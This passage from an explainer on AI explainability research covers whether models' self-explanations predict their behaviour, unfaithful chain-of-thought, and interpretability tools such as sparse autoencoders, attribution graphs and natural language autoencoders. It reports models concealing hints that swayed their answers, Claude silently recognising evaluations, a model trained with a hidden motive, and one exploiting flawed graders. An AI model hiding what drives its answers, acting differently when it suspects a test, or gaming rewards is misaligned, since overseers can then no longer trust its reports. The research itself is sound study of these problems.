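Other cases are harder to excuse. In one dilemma, a self-driving car can continue into a barrier, killing its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that both options kill four people and that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. A reader who believed this would expect it to stay on course when the researchers swapped the sexes, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5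 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation gave her occupation as the main reason and didn't mention race or marital status. It then predicted that a black, divorced woman with the same job earned less. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair can't show which of them mattered.

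Mayne and colleagues mostly found no general tendency for models to hide the influence of traits such as race and sex. In the income data, changing someone's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. In the breast cancer data, radiation therapy was the feature most associated with highly misleading explanations. The models seem to have been worse at describing how they weighed complicated, relevant facts than at reporting a bias.

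Randomness also doesn't explain most of the failures. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so nobody could predict it perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score by repeatedly asking two models the same questions. The estimated maximum normalised gain was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but both scored about 35%.

### Do people gain as much as model judges?

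All of Mayne and colleagues' observers were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and collected explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Two language models acted as judges, and explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger one's by about 0.15.

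In the human study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 without explanations to 0.634 with them. With 700 predictions in each phase, that is a difference of 14 answers, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations therefore made the volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate, although Hong and Roth describe the result as an improvement for people as well as judges.

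The judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that the volunteers answered, a judge made the same yes/no prediction as a human only about 60% of the time. The scoring may explain part of the difference, since judges could decline to guess if they lacked information, while the volunteers had to guess. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, worse than chance, probably because declining to guess counted as a mistake. If so, some of the judges' gain from explanations came from guessing more often.

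The volunteers also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the new question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a volunteer used this to predict its answer about whether few American students are guaranteed lunch. Volunteers sometimes remained unsure because the explanation didn't cover the condition that had changed. A persuasive but irrelevant detail in an explanation could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One volunteer reasoned that because the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, it would judge police work to be dangerous.

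### Which kind of explanation helps most?

A language model's self-explanation can be reasoning it writes before it answers or a justification it writes afterwards. Feature attributions can also explain a language model if someone puts them into words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these kinds of explanation on three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to find which ones most influenced the answer, and a fixed template turned the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

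| Explanation | Average gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 points |
| Most influential sentence | 13.8 points |
| Most influential sentence and the key words in it | 8.6 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 points |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by a language model | 2.1 points |
| Most influential word | −0.3 points |

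A stiffly worded template that quoted the right sentence helped the judge far more than a fluent paraphrase or the model's own justification. Single words, which many attribution displays highlight, were useless here because the judge couldn't interpret them without context.

Much of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning remained when Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no founding date for the Eastern office. This is information about the passage, so it would help predict any careful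 reader's answer.

The ranking differs in other experiments. In Hong and Roth's study of yes/no questions, justifications did slightly better than step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations the Qwen 3 models gave to users were more predictive than their private reasoning, which was more than five times as long. They suggest that the predictors had trouble finding the relevant points in so much text. The best format seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on how much the predictor has to read.

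### What stated reasoning leaves out

Other research tests whether models' explanations mention influences that the researchers know about. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions to push models towards a particular answer. The models often gave that answer, but their step-by-step reasoning justified it on other grounds. A 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended this kind of test to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

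Reasoning models produce a private train of thought and a visible answer, and the two can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its private reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. A user who saw only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases.

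A model can also mention a cue without admitting that it followed it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models on cues about what somebody would prefer, and counted how often models that followed a cue stated in their reasoning that they had decided to follow it. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue only implied the preference. They also stated it less often when the cue came from a tool, such as a search result, instead of from the user. The tool result is a problem for anyone who supervises AI agents by reading their reasoning, since agents get much of their information from tools.

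### How an incomplete explanation can still be predictive

Explanations can have these omissions and still produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured. Suppose a language model screens loan applications. It approves everyone with a clean repayment record unless they live in one district, and it explains every approval by pointing to the clean record. Researchers alter 100 approved applications. In 90 they change the record or some irrelevant detail, and in 10 they move the applicant to the district. An observer who relies on the explanation predicts the first 90 correctly and the other 10 incorrectly. If observers without the explanation get 70 right, the explanation reduces errors from 30 to 10, a normalised gain of 67%, even though it omits a rule that may well be illegal.

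A regulator who suspects discrimination would alter only the district. Observers given the same explanation would then get every prediction wrong. If observers without it were right half the time, the normalised gain would be −100%. The model and its explanation are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of altered questions.

Mayne and colleagues point out that the experiments with hints are a special case of the prediction test, where the only altered question is the original plus the hint. Those experiments check for one particular omission. The test that Mayne and colleagues ran averages over ordinary differences between people, so a model can do well on it and still leave out the influence a regulator cares about most.

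An explanation can help someone predict a model's answers even when it describes the wrong process. A language model may describe adding two numbers by carrying the one when its internal calculation works quite differently. Someone who believes the description will still predict the model's sums correctly. Hong and Roth accept this and don't treat their results as evidence that explanations reflect what happens inside a model. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict related answers, so their test measures faithfulness by definition.

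Researchers have to choose how far the altered question should be from the original. When Mayne and colleagues allowed records to differ in up to five features instead of one, the gain shrank. If the questions are too far apart, the observer also needs facts that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example from Yanda Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to show that the hummingbird is heavier. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

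Questions that researchers or language models invent can also describe impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method that changes one fact at a time, it turned a cancer patient in her sixties into one in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Real records avoid this problem, but they rarely include the unusual combinations that would expose a hidden rule.

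The type of alteration also affected Hong and Roth's results. Some of their altered questions changed a quantity ("Do all birds fly?" became "Do some birds fly?"), some replaced a key term, and others added background facts or reversed an assumption. Replacing a term produced the largest gains for the weaker judge in most comparisons, while changing a quantity produced some of the largest gains for the stronger judge. For the human volunteers, adding background facts produced the largest gain, 6 points. Questions written by GPT-3.5 produced a small loss.

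### Training models to explain themselves better

If researchers can measure how well a model's explanations help others predict its behaviour, they can also reward the model for giving more helpful ones. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for step-by-step reasoning. A second model read the reasoning and predicted the first model's answer to an altered question, and the training rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions. On questions with planted hints, the second model became 35 percentage points better at detecting whether a hint had influenced the answer. On more varied questions, its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

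To make the varied questions difficult, Hase and Potts kept only those on which the two models disagreed about the correct answer, so the second model couldn't succeed by giving its own answer. Even so, the contrast suggests that a model can learn to report hints without learning to explain itself in general. The training also didn't carry over from hints in favour of an answer to hints against one.

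Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to describe how they behave across a whole class of requests, which is closer to a global explanation. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. The model replied that it wouldn't respond to them, but when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it wrote one.

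One method samples a model's stated rule and its response to a specific request separately, and a panel of language-model judges scores whether the two are consistent. Training can then reward the model either for stating rules that fit what it already does (explanation training) or for giving responses that fit the rules it already states (behaviour training).

Pres and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with a known answer. They trained a model to imitate flips of 100 biased coins and asked it to state each coin's chance of landing heads. For coins it had learned only from flips, the stated chances fitted the model's own flips worse than a single average for all the coins would have (an R² of −0.23, where 1 is a perfect fit). After explanation training, the R² rose to 0.65, and it was almost as high for ten coins left out of this training.

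Another model predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without reading Llama's own rules about which requests it refuses. Before explanation training, reading the rules made the predictions slightly worse, with a normalised gain of −9%. Training raised the gain to 81%. In a separate test, the other model wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to its own rules. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards, mainly because its rules had become more accurate. The training method limits how much Llama's behaviour can change.

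Behaviour training cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalised gain fell to −29%. The model became safer, but its rules remained vague, so reading them still didn't help anyone predict its refusals. Training the rules and the behaviour together gave a gain of 66% and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

Rewarding consistency can also lead to empty explanations. Pres and colleagues found that models tended to drift towards rules such as "be safe", which fit almost any response and so don't help anyone predict what the model will do. To discourage this, they asked for specific conditions and gave the judges conflicting ethical theories, so that the judges would disagree about a vague rule. This did not always work. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so its training contained few refusals that could have shown a vague rule to be wrong. Pres and colleagues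 recommend adding requests on both sides of a rule's boundary. They did not test whether models still follow the improved rules when people try to make them break those rules.

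## What do we learn by looking inside a neural network?

A language model's explanation of how it reaches its answers can be wrong and still help people predict those answers. To find out how the model actually reaches them, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes between the question and the answer.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can print all the activations, but nothing indicates what the numbers stand for.

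The obvious place to start is the single neuron, a unit that computes one number, but many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things rather than to one concept. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it respond to both cats and chairs, and couldn't tell which one was present. Three neurons form only three pairs, but 1,000 form almost 500,000, so a large network could use combinations to represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

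### Splitting an activation into internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of internal features and rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training penalises both the gap between h and the sum and the use of many features at once. In the toy example, the dictionary would contain cat = (1, 1, 0), chair = (1, 0, 1) and bread = (0, 1, 1). The activation (2, 2, 0) would then be written as "cat, at strength 2".

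The features come without names, so researchers or a language model label each one by looking at the passages of text where it is strongest and working out what they have in common. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. According to Anthropic's early account, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a small dictionary gives a coarse view that is easier to understand, while a large one brings out subtler properties.

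A feature's label is a guess until someone changes the feature and checks how the output changes. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. When the researchers amplified a feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote and wasn't just correlated with the topic.

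Later results were less encouraging. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams obtained different dictionaries for the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no religious connection. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, using features generally worked no better than simpler methods. The usual quality scores often can't show whether a feature reflects something the network learned. Sparse autoencoders therefore need the kind of check researchers ran on saliency maps, such as a comparison with a network with random weights.

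### Tracing one answer through the network

An internal feature shows what a network represents at one point, but not what the network does with it next. An attribution graph traces how features affect one another and lead to a single output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from a surrogate that replaces the neurons in each layer with a much larger set of features, trained to imitate what the neurons contribute to later layers. About a hundred of these features are active for any one token. On its own, the surrogate for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts that remained after the researchers removed the easiest ones and those the original got wrong.

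To explain one output, they correct the surrogate for that prompt alone. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as separate error terms that nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. On that prompt, the corrected surrogate gives exactly the same output as the original, and the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

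effect of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

In an attribution graph, the effects that reach a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, the "Texas" feature contributes 2 to that total. A SHAP explanation divides only the final output among the model's inputs, whereas an attribution graph also divides each intermediate step among the steps before it.

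The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes, and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes remain, and researchers group the related ones by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method, using 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

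In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which push the model to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to "Austin".

The graph describes the surrogate, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model after fixing their labels and groups. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

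They then ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt would have produced the same answer even if the model had memorised both sentences. Changing only the middle step shows that the answer depends on it.

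The method also revealed how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for "near 92" at the end. A parallel path handles only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

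Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. If they are right, the model's explanation need not match how it adds.

### Knowing the mechanism and knowing the behaviour

An attribution graph is a local explanation because it covers one output on one prompt. Unlike a counterfactual or a SHAP value, it shows the steps that produced the output. But it doesn't show how the model behaves in general. From the Dallas graph, we can't tell whether the model would follow the same steps for Miami or even name the right capital.

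The reverse also holds. Someone could ask the model about every American city and learn exactly what it answers without finding out how.

Parts of a mechanism can still recur in surprising places. A test made up only of addition problems would have missed two other uses of the feature for adding 6 and 9. The feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one measurement had started at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted an end at minute 45. It also helped the model complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

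For a global explanation of this kind, researchers would have to read the connections between features without first choosing a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this successfully for the addition of small numbers. But the connections were generally harder to read than the graphs for single prompts, because many connections interfere with one another.

Even for one output, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. With a good graph, a trained reader can spot the main steps within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in an hour or two, though tests on the original model can take longer.

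Holding attention fixed causes one of the gaps. The graph shows that information moved between two words, but not why. When the model completed a French sentence about the opposite of "small", a crucial step appeared to work by changing attention, so the graph couldn't show it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn that if they looked for something like deception in a model and didn't find it, they might have missed it.

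### Turning an activation into text

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs require expert interpretation, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary words. One such model, called an activation oracle, takes an activation and answers questions about it. Developers can train it only on questions whose answers they can establish.

A natural language autoencoder avoids this restriction. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it starts with three copies of the same language model, and its training repeats four steps:

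1. The first copy, which never changes, processes some text, and the researchers record one of its activations.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives only this activation and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately.

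The score for the round trip is:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score would be 0 for a reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the mean activation, and 1 for a perfect one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that initial training of both copies on summaries of the text that had produced each activation brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The full procedure raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

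Empty explanations score poorly on the test. A description such as "this is a piece of text" fits every activation, so it doesn't help reconstruct any particular one. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the words have their ordinary meaning, because the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

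In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to find similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though only in about half of the poems they examined.

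To test whether the plan mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

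Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the push might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, the push produced more odd numbers than a random push did. The edit didn't name any number, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose its answer.

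Anthropic also uses the method to look for things a model represents but doesn't write down. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude recognised it was being tested, although it never said so. On a widely used coding benchmark, the figure was 26%, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the signs became rarer when they made the test scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions are roughly right.

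The most direct test of usefulness was an auditing game. Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have one hidden motive behind dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An automated auditor had to work out the motive without seeing the training data used to implant it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

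The descriptions also contain invented details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch this error by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred across several neighbouring tokens. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

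The round trip helps a little with this problem. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. False claims related to the text also improve the reconstruction, which gives the verbaliser some incentive to keep them.

The method also requires a lot of compute. Training uses reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the verbaliser then writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers it impractical to use the method to describe every token of a long conversation or to monitor a model throughout its training.

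### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed single neurons were unreadable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that belief in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

A neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped make it a standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts, but he now argues that it responds to a pointed, V-like shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is good evidence for Cammarata's new interpretation, because no one would expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to a pool table.

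Cammarata's evidence on language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate halves. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his estimate that nearly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a sample of 500 neurons from the much older GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning for about 70%. His earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

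Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, and the first depended on the early automated tools of 2023.

Whether a neuron has one job also depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalisation, meaning that a neuron adds related roles to its original one during training. The same neuron could also be described as having several meanings and a known history. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix concepts. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to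 clarify that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. They used this result to trace circuits through the neurons without training a separate dictionary of features. A sparse description needs only a small share of the neurons for any one output, but those neurons could still have different meanings in different texts.

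If these findings hold up, researchers will need fewer tools to interpret a network and will lose less information in the process. They will still have to work out how the neurons combine. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan.

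### Testing the tools on behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers created both the hidden motive in the auditing game and the hints used to test self-explanations. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether tools that read activations also help with odd behaviour that researchers did not create. They built CHIVE, an automated system that finds such behaviour and investigates its causes by editing prompts.

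CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then proposes causes and tests them. In each test, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. A typical investigation includes 10 to 15 tests and costs about $1.90. A judge model then scores how well the tests support the explanation.

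In one case, Gemma 3 27B described a short program with a function called randomNum. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input, so the inputs 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The program called the inputs "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

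The experiments show that Gemma relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. This explains the model's behaviour, but not how the network produced it. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a version of the counterfactual prediction test. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. Edits that had changed it by at least 50 points supplied the true claims, and edits that had changed it by 15 or less supplied the false ones. The false claims were plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth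 testing.

Some predictors saw only the conversation and the edit. Others could also query a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. For Gemma, the researchers used 1,294 claims and varied how much the predictor could query. The change in AUC (the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one) stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better as predictors, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help.

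Some of the tools' outputs corrected a prediction, for example by revealing that the model had memorised an association, but others misled the predictor or left out the relevant point. The outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed, but not the connection between them. Of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6%.

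This helps explain why the same kinds of tools succeed in audits. When researchers train a model to hide something, the secret tends to show up in its activations even when nothing in the conversation suggests it. If a model has learned to conceal a particular word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before it answers but absent from the conversation. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from the flawed programs that grade answers during training. Features for those flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant.

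In the randomNum case, by contrast, the predictor could already read "max" and "min" in the prompt, so a tool that reports them adds no information. The predictor needed to know that different names would have prevented the mistake.

Defenders of natural language autoencoders can reply that the tool is meant to suggest explanations, which researchers then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

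Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described this behaviour and three others from the same work to two older Claude models and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The planned rhyme is the least convincing of the four cases, because Lindsey and colleagues had already published a similar finding in 2025, and the models' training data may have included it. It is also easier to describe a behaviour clearly once you know its cause. Karvonen and colleagues still see a use for the tools in scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual.

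The CHIVE paper acknowledges that its test is only a stand-in for the situations where people need tools for looking inside a model. Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun the model doesn't need a prediction of the result. The tools matter most when that experiment isn't possible, such as when someone asks whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. CHIVE also selects behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, and these may not resemble the harder cases.

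The test covered only tools that read activations. The missing connection between cause and behaviour may lie in the network's weights, or current tools may fail to extract it from the activations. Attribution graphs might do better because they trace connections, but the test didn't include them. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predictors from changing the model's activations, since doing so would come close to running the experiment itself. They don't know how well a perfect tool could have done under that rule.

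CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 22,000 investigations of its own behaviour, asking it whether a given edit to a conversation would change what it had done. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its own investigations of itself, so that its improvement couldn't come from a stronger investigator. Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to conversations from a different source. They also improved at recognising when a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints.

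On the new edits, both came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations, but neither clearly surpassed it. The training may therefore have taught them what another capable model could already infer from the conversations, which is consistent with the researchers finding no privileged self-knowledge.

Training the models to write full explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to hints rose from 59% to 68%, while the smaller model's did not improve. On new cases of odd behaviour, the explanations helped weaker observers predict what the model would do but misled stronger observers, because their confident, specific claims about the effects of edits were often wrong.

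## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A doctor who uses a diagnostic model has to decide what to do for the patient. She doesn't need to predict the model's output, because she can see it on her screen. An explanation could teach her a lot about the model and still leave her decision unchanged, or make it worse.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging explanations by the decisions people make with them. They use the value of information to work out how much an explanation could improve a decision, then compare that with how much it actually does.

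### The value of a signal

In decision theory, the state is the fact the decision-maker doesn't know. She chooses among actions, a payoff is the score an action gets in a given state, and a signal is anything she observes before choosing. In Guo and colleagues' main example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if he doesn't. Skipping it scores a fixed amount, which they set at 0.5, so the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease is above 50%.

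Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. With no other information, the doctor does best to skip every biopsy, which gives an average payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 for ordering them all. Now suppose that 50 of the patients have a shadow on their chest X-ray. Of these, 35 have the disease, compared with 5 of the other 50. A doctor who knows these figures can order biopsies only for patients with a shadow. The average payoff is then 0.7 for those patients, 0.5 for the rest and 0.6 overall, so the X-ray adds 0.1 to the average payoff per patient.

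In general, the best possible average payoff with a signal V is:

R(V) = average over v of [ max over actions a of the expected payoff of a, given v ]

The value of information is R(V) − R(∅), the best average payoff with the signal V minus the best average payoff without any signal. Both are the payoffs of an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the best action, so nobody who sees the same signals can do better on average.

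### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Suppose the ideal reasoner has the patient's data X and the model's prediction Ŷ, and then receives an explanation Z, such as a heatmap that highlights part of the X-ray. Guo and colleagues prove that the explanation adds nothing:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof relies on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the state, for instance by discarding details or adding noise. Blackwell showed that a garbled signal is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision. A blurred copy of an X-ray is a garbling of the X-ray. A heatmap is a garbling of the X-ray and the prediction together, because a program calculates it from them without any other information about the patient.

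The same argument applies to the prediction. If the reasoner sees everything the model used, the prediction doesn't help either, because it is only a processed version of that data. The theorem therefore allows that explanations could still help in practice, but anyone who expects them to must believe that people don't make full use of the information they already have.

A doctor may overlook a faint shadow until a heatmap draws her attention to it. Another may judge the chances correctly but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation might help her see whether the AI's recommendation is sound. Guo and colleagues also describe someone whom most explanations can't help. She doesn't know how X-rays relate to the disease or how often the AI is right, so she has nothing to compare the explanation with. She would need to be told directly how likely the AI is to be right.

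The theorem is also compatible with the earlier finding that an explanation can narrow down what a model could be. In the biopsy problem, the disease is unknown, but the ideal reasoner already knows how every signal relates to it. A refused loan applicant doesn't know the bank's model. A counterfactual gives her new information because she would have to run the model on other inputs to work it out herself. It also has decision-theoretic value if it affects a choice she faces, such as whether to pay off a debt before reapplying.

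### Three values of an explanation

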